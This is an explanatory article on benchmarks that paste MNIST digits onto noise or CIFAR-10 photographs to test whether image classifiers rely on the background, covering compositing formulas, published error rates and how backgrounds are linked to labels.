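# Background-confound benchmarks: testing whether image classifiers rely on the background, with digits pasted onto noise or photographs

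## What a background-confound benchmark tests

A background-confound benchmark uses a set of images to test whether an image classifier relies on the object in a picture or on the background. Each image has an object, often a handwritten digit, pasted onto noise or a photograph. The backgrounds correlate with the correct labels in the training images, but the test images change that pairing. A classifier that relies on the object keeps most of its accuracy after this change, unlike one that relies on the background.

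An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. The classifiers studied here are neural networks, whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss for each one, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. This is called empirical risk minimisation. The procedure does not specify which pixels should matter. Researchers then test the network on images kept out of training and report the error rate, which is the share of images it labels incorrectly. Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate.

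The digits usually come from MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*. It has 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 (blank paper) to 255 (full ink). These values already mark where the digit is, which makes it easy to paste onto a background. The digits are also easy to classify. Published error rates range from 12.0% for a plain linear classifier to 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks. LeNet-5, a small network that is still a standard model in digit-on-background work, has an error rate of 0.95%. So when a network fails on a digit over a photograph, the shape of the digit is seldom the reason.

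The photographs usually come from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 of them for training (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each of its ten classes has 6,000 images: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A digit with a two-pixel border fits one of these photographs exactly. The whole photograph, including any frog or ship in it, then serves as background, because the foreground is only what determines the correct label, which here is the digit.

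### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its best-known example, most training photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can lower its loss by responding to the grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach.

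The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the top tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were about water, beach and the absence of people, and none named an animal. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it, because it covers only a handful of pictures and one product. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), presents the popular variant, with cows in pastures and camels in deserts, as a thought experiment.

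An ordinary test set cannot expose this kind of rule. Researchers normally make one by splitting a single collection at random, so the test images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with the training images. If 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, about 95% of the cows in each part do too. The grass rule therefore works as well on the test images as on the training images and gets a high test score.

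Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example without photographs. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also fit an i.i.d. test set, so a perfect score on it doesn't show which rule the network learned. Their small, fully connected network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance on images that broke the pattern. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether a cue becomes a shortcut therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

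MNIST shows how test sets come to resemble training sets. Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote its digits, and the employees' writing is cleaner. LeCun and colleagues drew equally from the two groups for both the training set and the test set, with no writer appearing in both. Mixing the sources is sensible for comparing classifiers fairly, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling makes the two sets more alike and discards information about which patterns hold from one source to the next.

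### Distraction and reliance

Each image combines a foreground *f* and a background *b*, and only *f* determines the label *y*.

Two designs use this same method, and people often confuse them. An image of a 3 over a photograph of a ship could belong to either, because the designs differ in how *b* and *y* vary together across the training set.

A nuisance background *b* is independent of the digit label *y*, so P(*b* | *y*) = P(*b*) and neither helps predict the other. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) made their well-known MNIST variations this way in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*. Such backgrounds make the task harder, and the increase in error over plain digits measures how much they interfere with classification. They cannot show whether a network would rely on a background that predicts the label, because these backgrounds don't predict it, apart from chance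 patterns in a small training set.

With a confounded background, P(*b* | *y*) differs between labels in the training data, so the background predicts the label although it is irrelevant to the label's meaning. This can make the training task easier. A low error rate on images that keep this link is therefore ambiguous, but the rise in error when the link is removed measures how much the network relies on the background. A network can do well on this design and badly on one where the background is independent of the label, or the reverse, so the description "MNIST with backgrounds" doesn't identify which property a paper tested.

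Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built both designs from the same two datasets. They placed items from Fashion-MNIST, a clothing counterpart to MNIST, on CIFAR-10 photographs and tied the photograph's class to the clothing label with strength *p*. With ten classes, *p* = 0.1 amounts to random assignment, which gives a nuisance background. At 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 the background is confounded. In other versions, they replaced the linked background with a coloured square in the corner or a colour cast over the whole image. As *p* rose, a standard convolutional network became more accurate on test images that kept the link and less accurate on those with randomly assigned cues. The loss was largest for the coloured square and the colour cast, so a photograph's class may be harder to exploit than a flat colour.

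Terminology varies more in the wider literature. Puli (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, calls the background of an animal photograph a nuisance even when it predicts the animal, and uses "nuisance-randomized" for the case where the background and the label are independent. Whatever terms a paper uses, the important question is whether *b* predicts *y* in training.

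### Two rules with the same training error

In the smallest possible confounded training set, every 3 is pasted onto the same photograph of a ship and every 7 onto the same photograph of a frog. A classifier could label these images by either of two rules. The digit rule returns the digit, and the background rule returns 3 for the ship and 7 for the frog.

| Image | In the training set? | Correct label | Digit rule | Background rule |
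|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on ship | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 on frog | yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 on frog | no | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 on ship | no | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The training error of a rule *h* on *n* images is (1/*n*) Σ 1[*h*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ*], the fraction of images *xᵢ* whose label *yᵢ* the rule gets wrong. The digit rule and the background rule both have zero training error. Adding more images of the same two kinds wouldn't change this, because the rules disagree only on combinations of digit and background that the training set lacks. On those combinations, the digit rule has an error rate of 0% and the background rule has an error rate of 100%.

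D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from structural failure, where the misleading cue carries information that the proper features lack, so the predictor with the lowest error has to use it. Clearly legible digits on backgrounds that perfectly predict the label are a clear example of underspecification. With real digits, the two rules are not quite equal. LeNet-5 misreads about 1% of plain MNIST test digits, while a rule that only has to tell ten fixed photographs apart can make no errors, so an in-distribution test favours the background rule, if anything.

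In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used a closely related task to test which features a network learns. They stacked an MNIST image on a CIFAR-10 image, pairing a zero with an automobile for one class and a one with a truck for the other, so that each half predicted the label perfectly. To see which half a trained network used, they randomly reassigned one half among the test images and left the other in place. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the CIFAR images left it unchanged. They argue that training favours the simplest feature that works so strongly that it excludes the others. A later analysis of the same task, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), disputes that the exclusion is complete. It treats the top ranks in a spectral analysis of the networks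 as their most important features, and finds that the networks generally do use the CIFAR half.

In that experiment the digit was the easy cue, because the other half of the image varied over thousands of different cars and trucks. Putting every 3 on the same photograph makes the background the easy cue instead. *Masking your problems away* (Nouwens, 2026) tests this case. It is one of four bachelor theses that students at Delft University of Technology submitted in January 2026, which provide much of the recent evidence on MNIST digits over CIFAR-10. With a single photograph per digit class, LeNet-5 reached almost 100% accuracy on new digits over the training photographs and 15% on new digits over new photographs, where guessing gives 10%. The natural explanation, which Nouwens gives, is that one fixed background is easier to learn than a digit in many people's handwriting.

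I would not turn this into a general law that backgrounds win.

Whether a classifier relies on the digit or the background depends on which is simpler in the dataset, on the architecture, and partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce predictors with different shortcuts.

### Why researchers paste images together

In ordinary photographs, it is hard to tell whether the background caused a classifier's failure, because other things often change with it. Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.06% at sites seen in training and 41.04% at new sites, but the lighting, camera type and angle changed between sites along with the background. Cropping the images to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, lowered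 the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at old ones, so scenery alone may not explain the gap.

Whoever makes a pasted image chooses the background cue and so knows what it is. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, another of the Delft theses, gives each digit its own set of CIFAR-10 photographs, with no overlap between sets, so the photograph alone is enough to predict the label. The same photographs can then be put behind the wrong digits at test time, which changes only the pairing. New photographs would remove the cue but would also be unfamiliar, and either change could raise the error, which matters when reading a result like the 15% above. Hidayat also trains a network on the digits with the background removed, to check that the digits are legible by themselves.

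Pasted-digit benchmarks are unrealistic. A deployed classifier will not meet anything like a black digit over a tiny photograph of a frog, and backgrounds that always reveal the label are rarer in practice than backgrounds partly correlated with it. Benchmarks made from photographs of real objects, such as Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, *Noise or Signal*, 2020), are closer to ordinary use but allow less control. Background correlations remain a problem in large models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes them as a particular source of error in vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, which many people use for image classification, and gives the medical example of a classifier that links a disease to the scanner that took the picture.

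Work on a pasted benchmark follows a fixed order because each step limits the next. The maker first composes the images, deciding how digit and background share the pixels, and then links backgrounds to labels, which sets how strong and how complicated the cue is. Next, the maker splits the images into training, validation and test sets. Researchers can then measure reliance on the background from differences in error rate, compare models and training methods on that measure, and judge whether the differences are large and stable enough to believe.

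## Pasting a digit onto noise or a photograph

An MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph differ in size and in number of colour channels, so they need some preparation before they can share an image. Nouwens combines them in four steps:

1. Pad the digit with two rows or columns of zeros on every side, which takes it from 28 by 28 to 32 by 32 pixels. Zero means blank paper, so the photograph will show through the padding.
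2. Copy the digit's grey values into three channels, for red, green and blue.
3. Divide every value in both images by 255, so that all values run from 0 to 1.
4. Blend the two images, pixel by pixel and channel by channel.

The blend follows the formula

pixel = (1 − M) × C + M × colour

where M is the digit's value at that pixel, C is the photograph's value, and colour is the value of a fully inked pixel: 0 for a black digit and 1 for a white one. M works as an opacity. Where it is 0 the photograph comes through unchanged, and where it is 1 the digit covers the photograph completely. Many of the values in between lie along the edges of strokes.

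At a grey pixel with M = 0.75 and C = 0.6, the photograph contributes 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. A black digit adds nothing, so the result stays at 0.15, while a white digit adds 0.75 to give 0.90. For a coloured digit, the calculation runs once per channel. Nouwens also tried magenta, with red, green and blue values of 0.99, 0.24 and 0.71, which turns the same grey pixel into roughly 0.89, 0.33 and 0.68. Magenta stands out more than black or white because it is rarer in CIFAR-10. The choice of colour also affects how much a network relies on the background.

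Rearranging the formula gives pixel − C = M × (colour − C), which is the contrast between the digit and the photograph under it. The contrast falls to zero wherever the photograph has the same colour as the digit. A black 3 on a dark photograph can be almost invisible, and a classifier that misses it may not have relied on the background. A digit-only control will not reveal this problem, because removing the background also removes the dark pixels that hid the digit.

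### Other ways of combining the pixels

"MNIST digits on CIFAR-10" can mean several different kinds of image, even among the four Delft theses. *Impact of Dissimilarity Loss on Out of Distribution Generalization* (Hidayat and Cazacu, 2026) uses a hard silhouette. It turns the digit into a binary mask, which marks each pixel as either digit or background, and makes the photograph black under the mask. The pixel in the example becomes 0 instead of 0.15. The difference is larger at the edge of a stroke. With M = 0.1, blending leaves the photograph at 0.54, close to its original 0.6, while a mask that counts every non-zero value as ink makes the pixel fully black. Such a mask produces thicker strokes with jagged edges, and a higher cut-off makes the strokes thinner.

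Bakker (2026), in *Evaluation of Similarity Loss on Out of Distribution generalization of Neural Networks*, multiplies the padded digit by the photograph. Taken literally, this gives M × C, which is 0.45 for the example pixel and 0 everywhere outside the digit, so the image is black except where the photograph shows through the strokes. Inverting the digit first, by replacing M with 1 − M, gives (1 − M) × C, which is the same as blending with a black digit. The thesis probably uses inverted digits, because the caption to the example images names a boat, a cat and a deer as backgrounds, and these would be hard to recognise through the strokes of a digit. But Bakker doesn't mention inversion, so anyone rebuilding the dataset from the written description alone could get a very different one. The order of steps also matters, because padding a digit with zeros after inverting it would put a black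 frame around every image.

Voina (2022), in *A discovery of neural network architectures for context-dependent computations*, makes the digit partly see-through. The mask again covers every non-zero pixel of the digit. Outside it the background stays as it is, and inside it

pixel = T × C + (1 − T) × M

where T is the transparency. At T = 0 the digit is opaque, and as T approaches 1 it fades into the background. M now sets the brightness of the digit and not its opacity, which has an odd effect at the edges. An opaque edge pixel with M = 0.1 takes the value 0.1 whatever lies under it, so on a bright background a white stroke gets a thin dark outline. Nouwens's formula with a white digit gives 0.64 for the same edge pixel over 0.6, with no outline.

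Ganin and Lempitsky made MNIST-M for research on domain adaptation (training on one kind of image for use on another). Each image is the absolute difference between a digit and a patch of a colour photograph, so the stroke looks like a negative of the patch beneath it. The stroke disappears where the patch is mid-grey, because inverting a pixel value of 0.5 gives 0.5.

| Method | Formula | Digit pixel (M = 0.75, C = 0.6) | Background pixel (M = 0, C = 0.6) |
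|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, black digit | (1 − M)C | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Blend, white digit | (1 − M)C + M | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Black silhouette | 0 under the mask, C elsewhere | 0 | 0.60 |
| Multiplication, digit not inverted | MC | 0.45 | 0 |
| Multiplication, digit inverted | (1 − M)C | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Transparency, T = 0.5 | TC + (1 − T)M under the mask, C elsewhere | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| Absolute difference | \|C − M\| | 0.15 | 0.60 |

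Adding noise to a digit image differs from pasting a digit onto noise. In *The n-MNIST handwritten digit dataset*, by Basu, Karki and colleagues, the noise covers the whole image, including the strokes. One version has Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.5, another has motion blur of five pixels, and the third combines noise with half the contrast. The noise damages the digit too, although they describe it as imitating background clutter, and there is no separate background that a researcher could swap for another.

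### The 2007 benchmark

Larochelle and colleagues made the datasets that started this line of work to test whether networks with several layers, which had only recently become trainable, had an advantage on problems where many things vary at once. They were not studying shortcuts. MNIST was too easy for their test, and NORB, a set of photographs of toys under varying lighting and clutter, was too hard and too large. So they built a series of tasks of intermediate difficulty by changing one or two things about MNIST digits.

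In mnist-back-rand, each background pixel gets its own random value from 0 to 255, all equally likely. In mnist-back-image, the background is a random patch from one of 20 black-and-white images downloaded from the internet, so training and test patches can come from the same image. The set excludes patches whose pixels vary little, such as plain sky, because they would hardly make the digit harder to recognize. Two other sets rotate the digit by a random angle, on a blank background (mnist-rot) or on an image patch (mnist-rot-back-image). Each set has 10,000 training images, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing, all at MNIST's original 28 by 28 pixels. The training sets are a sixth the size of MNIST's, which raises error rates somewhat even on plain digits.

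They compared six classifiers, none of them convolutional. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), which label a new image by comparing it with stored training examples. One used a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls as the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images grows, and the other used a polynomial kernel. The third classifier was an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. The other three were two deep belief networks, with one and three hidden layers, and a three-layer stack of autoassociators, which learn to reconstruct their own input through a bottleneck. These three were first trained to model the images without labels, one layer at a time, and then trained with labels.

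The test error rates, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Plain digits | Noise | Image patches | Rotated, on image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 3.03 | 14.58 | 22.61 | 32.62 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 3.69 | 16.62 | 24.01 | 37.59 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 4.69 | 20.04 | 27.41 | 42.17 |
| Deep belief network, one layer | 3.94 | 9.80 | 16.15 | 31.84 |
| Stacked autoassociators, three layers | 3.46 | 11.28 | 23.00 | 24.09 |
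| Deep belief network, three layers | 3.11 | 6.73 | 16.31 | 28.51 |

The confidence intervals are narrow, at most 0.43 points either way, because the test sets are so large.

All six classifiers did worse on noise than on a blank background, and worse still on image patches. Their scores on plain digits were a poor guide to how much worse they would do. The Gaussian-kernel SVM and the three-layer deep belief network had nearly equal error rates on plain digits, at 3.03% and 3.11%, but noise raised the SVM's to 14.58% and the network's to only 6.73%. The network was easily the best of the six on noise, but its error rate still more than doubled, so Larochelle and colleagues are generous in describing it as almost reaching its plain-digit performance.

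Larochelle and colleagues also conclude that deep models handle backgrounds best, but the results for image patches support this less well than the results for noise. On patches, the deep belief network with one layer did as well as the one with three (error rates of 16.15% and 16.31%, within the margin of error), and the three-layer stack of autoassociators did no better than the Gaussian-kernel SVM. Depth alone can't explain this, and the training method that the two deep belief networks share seems a likelier explanation. Oddly, the autoassociators' error rate was barely higher when the digits were rotated as well as placed on patches. Larochelle and colleagues suggest that this model was sensitive to its training settings, in which case its 23.00% error rate on upright digits with patches would understate how well the method can perform.

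Researchers still use these datasets. *Evolving Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2017) uses them to test networks designed by evolutionary search, with 12,000 training images, as many as the original training and validation sets combined. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) keeps the original split. The 2007 error rates come from methods with no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours, so they are a poor guide to how a current image classifier would perform.

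### Why smooth backgrounds do more damage than independent pixels

Image patches differ from uniform noise in several ways. Their pixel values are not equally likely, they contain objects and edges, and their neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, a property called spatial correlation. Larochelle and colleagues suspected spatial correlation and designed an experiment to vary it alone.

They drew each background from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in as many dimensions as the image has pixels. Its covariance matrix Σ sets how strongly each pair of pixels moves together. Writing *w* for the weight on the correlated part,

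Σ = *w*K + (1 − *w*)I

where I is the identity matrix, under which every pixel is independent, and K is a Gaussian kernel, under which the correlation between two pixels fades with the distance between them. The kernel's bandwidth was six pixels. In its usual form, K gives a correlation of 0.99 for adjacent pixels, 0.61 for pixels six apart and 0.14 for pixels twelve apart. They made six datasets, with *w* running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At 0 the background looks like television static, and at 1 it looks like soft clouds.

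A final step converted each Gaussian value into a grey level so that all levels were equally likely. Each individual pixel therefore has the same distribution in all six datasets, and only the relation between pixels changes. Any difference in error rate must come from that relation.

The error rates of all three classifiers (the Gaussian-kernel SVM, the autoassociators and the three-layer deep belief network) rose as the correlation grew, and the two deep models' lead over the SVM shrank. They retuned the training settings for each dataset but kept the deep models' layer sizes fixed. They acknowledge that this may have put the deep models at a disadvantage, since a more complicated background may need a larger network. The deep belief network already had 7,000 hidden units, and a larger one would have been impractical on their computers.

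The paper barely explains the effect, but simple arithmetic accounts for part of it. A unit in a neural network adds up many pixels, and so does a distance between two images. If the background pixels are independent, the bright and dark ones mostly cancel in a large sum. Correlated pixels cancel less because they tend to be too bright or too dark together. Suppose a unit averages a block of 5 by 5 background pixels, each with standard deviation σ before the conversion to grey levels. With independent pixels, the average has a standard deviation of σ/5, or 0.20σ. This rises to about 0.62σ with *w* = 0.4 and about 0.95σ with *w* = 1, where averaging 25 pixels barely reduces the noise.

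The same thing happens to the Gaussian-kernel SVM, which depends on squared distances between images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two unrelated uniform backgrounds averages 1/6 per pixel, or 100 over 600 background pixels. If the pixels are independent, this total has a standard deviation of only about 5. It is nearly constant, and adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which training digit is nearest. If all 600 pixels in each image shared one random value, the average would still be 100, but the standard deviation would be about 118. The nearest training image would then often be the one with the most similar background, whatever digit it showed.

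However, a classifier that compares neighbouring pixels could find a digit more easily on a smooth background than in static. Adjacent pixels in a smooth background are nearly equal, so a sharp jump between them almost certainly marks the edge of a stroke. Convolutional networks can learn one small filter for this comparison and apply it across the image, while the 2007 models had to learn it separately at each position from 10,000 images. Comparing neighbours helps less on photographs, which have sharp edges of their own, some about as wide as a pen stroke.

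Safaai, Reddy and Sabatini (2026), in *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry*, offer an explanation based on training. In a simplified linear model, a network learns along a direction (a particular weighted combination of pixels) at a speed proportional to the variance of the inputs along it. A correlated background concentrates its variance in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and these can dominate the weight updates although they carry no information about the digit. To reduce this effect, they replace each direction's variance λ with λ/(λ + *a*), where *a* is a small constant. With *a* = 1, the imbalance between directions with variances of 50 and 1 falls from 50:1 to about 2:1.

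They tested this mainly with direct feedback alignment, a training method that sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of through the network's own weights. The correction raised accuracy by 20.9 points on artificial data in which the high-variance directions were pure nuisance, but they did not confirm the predicted benefit on image-background benchmarks. The explanation therefore works on data built to satisfy its assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that it accounts for the errors on digits over photographs.

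### See-through digits on noise and on CIFAR-10

Voina, Shea-Brown and Mihalas (2023), in *A biologically inspired architecture with switching units can learn to generalize*, also compared noise with photographs as backgrounds, using a convolutional network and an adjustable digit. Cells in a mouse's visual cortex change how they process a scene when the animal starts to move, and the researchers asked whether a similar switch could help an artificial network cope with a change of background.

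Their *mnist+context dataset* has two halves. In MNIST+noise, each background pixel is the absolute value of a Gaussian random number, scaled so that the brightest pixel is 1. In MNIST+cifar, the background is a CIFAR-10 photograph converted to grey. According to Voina's dissertation, each digit is randomly assigned its own photograph, regardless of the photograph's class, so the background is independent of the digit's label. They used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. The main network was small, with one convolutional layer of 16 filters followed by a layer of 64 units.

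Its accuracy, when training and testing used the same type of background, was:

| Transparency T | MNIST+noise | MNIST+cifar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (opaque) | 96% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 67% | 25% |

When the digits are opaque, photographs lower accuracy by only three points more than noise does. The gap widens to nine points at a transparency of 0.5 and to 42 points at 0.85, where accuracy on photographs is not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

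Under the mask, the difference between a digit pixel and the background it covers is (1 − T) × (M − C), so a given transparency reduces the contrast by a fixed proportion. For the pixel used earlier, with M = 0.75 and C = 0.6, the difference is 0.15 for an opaque digit, 0.075 at half transparency and about 0.02 at 0.85, which is less than the ordinary variation between neighbouring pixels in many photographs. Some of the digits may be unreadable even to people, and without a score for human readers we can't tell how much of the 75% error rate is due to the network. As with a black digit on a dark photograph, testing on the digit alone wouldn't settle this, because even a very faint digit is easy to read on a blank background.

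The larger gap between noise and photographs fits the 2007 finding, since photographs are spatially correlated and this noise isn't. But it is weaker evidence than the correlated-noise experiment, because the two halves of the dataset differ in contrast as well as in correlation. The absolute value of a Gaussian is usually far below its maximum, so the noise backgrounds are dark and bright strokes stand out well against them. If each image is scaled separately, the average noise pixel is only about a quarter as bright as the brightest one. CIFAR-10 photographs are lighter on average.

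### Training on one type of background and testing on another

Voina and colleagues then tested a network trained on MNIST+noise on MNIST+cifar, and a network trained on MNIST+cifar on MNIST+noise. Each was significantly less accurate than a network trained on the background type it was tested on.

A shortcut could not have caused this drop, because neither type of background carried any information about the digit during training. The network still came to depend on the background's statistics. A filter that detects strokes well in noise may respond to every edge in a photograph. Training on backgrounds that are independent of the label therefore does not guarantee that a network will recognise digits on every background.

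Voina's dissertation examines which background changes do the most harm, using artificial noise whose spatial frequency ranges from low (broad blotches) to high (fine grain). An ordinary network did best on finer-grained test backgrounds, whatever it had trained on, and training on low-frequency backgrounds also gave satisfactory results. It did worst when trained on fine grain and tested on broad blotches. Low-frequency backgrounds are the spatially correlated ones, so these results agree with those of Larochelle and colleagues. Voina also found that training on blotchy backgrounds carries over to fine-grained ones much better than the reverse.

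Voina and colleagues then retrained the network on the second type of background without showing it the first type again. It learned the new type about as well as a fresh network would, but its accuracy on the original type dropped well below the earlier level, especially for see-through digits. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which happens because training on a new task changes the weights the network used for the old one. It occurred whichever type of background came first. Neither doubling the network's width nor using VGG-16, a much deeper network already trained on a large collection of photographs, prevented it.

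Giving the network the background type as an extra input didn't stop the forgetting, and neither did training it to output the type as well. Freezing the original weights and adding a few new "switching" units, which operate only on the second type of background, did stop it. With the units off, the network is the same one that learned the first type, so it can't forget. About five to ten units (per layer, or per position in a convolutional layer) were enough to match a network trained on the second type from the start. The units need a signal to turn them on. In most of the experiments the researchers supplied it, but a small additional network could also do so by distinguishing noise from photographs, which is fairly easy.

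The forgetting depends on showing the two types one after the other. Someone with both sets of images would normally mix them in training, which the experiment deliberately rules out. The drop from a simple change of background is harder to avoid, because nobody can train on every type of background in advance.

Unfamiliarity can also cause errors on confounded benchmarks, where new photographs are unfamiliar as well as lacking the cue. It may explain only a small share of those errors, because changing from one CIFAR-10 photograph to another is a much milder shift than changing from static to photographs. Training a second network on the same photographs, assigned to the digits at random, gives a direct estimate of that share. The second network has no shortcut available, so any accuracy it loses on new photographs is due to the unfamiliar backgrounds alone.

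## Linking backgrounds to labels so that a shortcut exists

A set of pasted digits contains a shortcut only if the choice of photograph depends on the digit's label. All four Delft theses make that choice in nearly the same way, and Hidayat describes the procedure most fully:

1. Balance the digits. MNIST has 6,742 training images of the digit 1 but only 5,421 of the digit 5, so the program drops images until every class has 5,421.
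2. Draw 10N photographs at random from CIFAR-10, ignoring their CIFAR labels.
3. Divide them into ten background sets of N photographs, one for each digit class, with no photograph in two sets.
4. For each training digit, pick one photograph from its class's set and keep that pairing for the whole of training.

Balancing leaves 54,210 training images and makes the score from random guessing exactly 10%. Without it, a network could do slightly better by answering 1, the most common digit, whenever the image was unclear. Because the pairings stay fixed, the network sees the same composite images in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Cazacu divides each class's digits equally among its N photographs. Hidayat draws a photograph at random for each digit, so at N = 64 most of the photographs appear between 75 and 95 times.

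| N | Photographs in total | Training digits per photograph | Average appearances in a batch of 64 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5,421 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 80 | 678 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 640 | 85 | 0.1 |

The photograph identifies the digit with certainty in every row, so the link is as strong at N = 64 as at N = 1. But at N = 64, a classifier has to recognise 64 times as many photographs to use the link.

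### Why N changes which cue is cheaper to learn

At N = 1 there are only ten photographs, so the network can predict the label from almost any property that separates them, such as the colour of a few corner pixels that the digit never covers. Those pixels are identical in all 5,421 images of a 3, so all of these images push the same weights in the same direction, whereas the strokes vary from writer to writer. The loss can therefore get close to zero before the network has learned much about strokes. After that the weights barely change, because the size of each update depends on the remaining error. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 receives a correction of only 0.001 at that output.

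At N = 64 the network would have to sort 640 photographs into ten arbitrary groups. The procedure ignores CIFAR labels, so each group contains about six photographs from every CIFAR class, with no visible feature common to all 64. Learning that one frog photograph goes with the digit 3 doesn't help with the next frog, which may go with 8, whereas a stroke pattern learned from one 3 helps with thousands of others. As N grows, the digits stay roughly as hard to learn while the backgrounds keep getting harder, so at some point the digit becomes the easier cue.

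Hidayat compares the background rule to a lookup table, and Cazacu writes that at large N there are too many backgrounds for a network of LeNet-5's complexity to learn. Cazacu's claim may be too strong, because LeNet-5 has about 62,000 weights, nearly a hundred for each of the 640 photographs at N = 64, and may well be able to store the table. Perhaps the digit rule lowers the loss sooner and leaves little for memorisation to reduce. Training LeNet-5 on the photographs without digits would help to separate these explanations. If it learned all 640 labels, limited capacity could not be the full explanation.

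Under either explanation, N is not an absolute scale of difficulty, because its effect also depends on the network and on how visible the digit is. Hidayat found that larger networks kept following the background at values of N where LeNet-5 had largely stopped, and Cazacu chose LeNet-5 partly because a more complex model might still learn the table at large N. Nouwens found that networks trained on magenta digits worked on new photographs at a smaller N than those trained on black or white ones. This fits the idea that networks start relying on the digit at a smaller N when it is easier to learn, although a magenta digit may also be easier to find on an unfamiliar photograph.

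### Particular pictures and kinds of picture

The Delft link is instance-level, meaning it connects a label to particular pictures. A network can use it only by memorising those pictures, and a new photograph carries no cue. A category-level link connects a label to a kind of picture, for example by putting every 0 on an aeroplane and every 1 on an automobile. A network that learns to recognise aeroplanes can use the cue on aeroplanes it has never seen. The Fashion-MNIST images of Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel have a category-level link. So does Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear on water, as Bakker explains.

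Using more photographs makes the shortcut harder to learn if they are assigned to digits at random, but easier if they are assigned by category. Suppose someone uses all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, with 5,000 for each digit, so that each photograph appears about once. With random assignment, the network has to memorise 50,000 unrelated pairs of photograph and digit, which is hardly easier than memorising every training image. With assignment by category, the photographs and their frequencies are the same, but the network needs only ten general rules, one for each category, and the variety of photographs helps it learn them.

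The type of link also determines what a test can show. With an instance-level link, N controls how hard the background cue is to learn, and putting new digits on new photographs removes the cue. But a network that follows such a link may have learned nothing general about ships or frogs, so the result is weak evidence of whether it would treat grass as a sign of a cow. A category-level link can test this, because new photographs from the linked category preserve the cue.

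A category-level cue is harder to remove. Every CIFAR-10 photograph belongs to one of the ten categories, so any new one still points to some digit, rightly or wrongly. A tester has to choose each background's category at random or use backgrounds of some other kind. The tester may also mistake a network's inability to recognise the categories for a lack of reliance on the background. A network that can't tell cats from dogs can't exploit a link between cats and 3s and dogs and 5s, even if it would rely heavily on a cue it could detect.

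When N is small, linking a digit to particular photographs can also link it to a category of photographs. If the only photograph behind the 3s shows a ship on blue water, a network may learn to answer 3 for any image with a lot of blue. It would then tend to answer 3 for new photographs of the sea, although the maker never intended a category-level link.

### Shortcut strength below 1.0

In Hidayat's data, the background always comes from the digit's own set, so the shortcut strength is 1.0. Hidayat lists this as a limitation because correlations in real data are often partial.

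At a strength of 0.95, about 51,500 of the 54,210 training images have a matching background. The other 2,710 or so have a photograph from another digit's set, which is about 271 images for each digit class, or 30 for each specific mismatch, such as a 3 on one of the 7s' photographs. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, so only the remaining 5% provide evidence against the background rule.

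The loss shows how much that evidence weighs. Cross-entropy is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The best a pure background reader can do at a strength of 0.95 is to give the matching digit a probability of 0.95 and each of the other nine 0.05/9, for an average loss of

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln(0.05/9) ≈ 0.31

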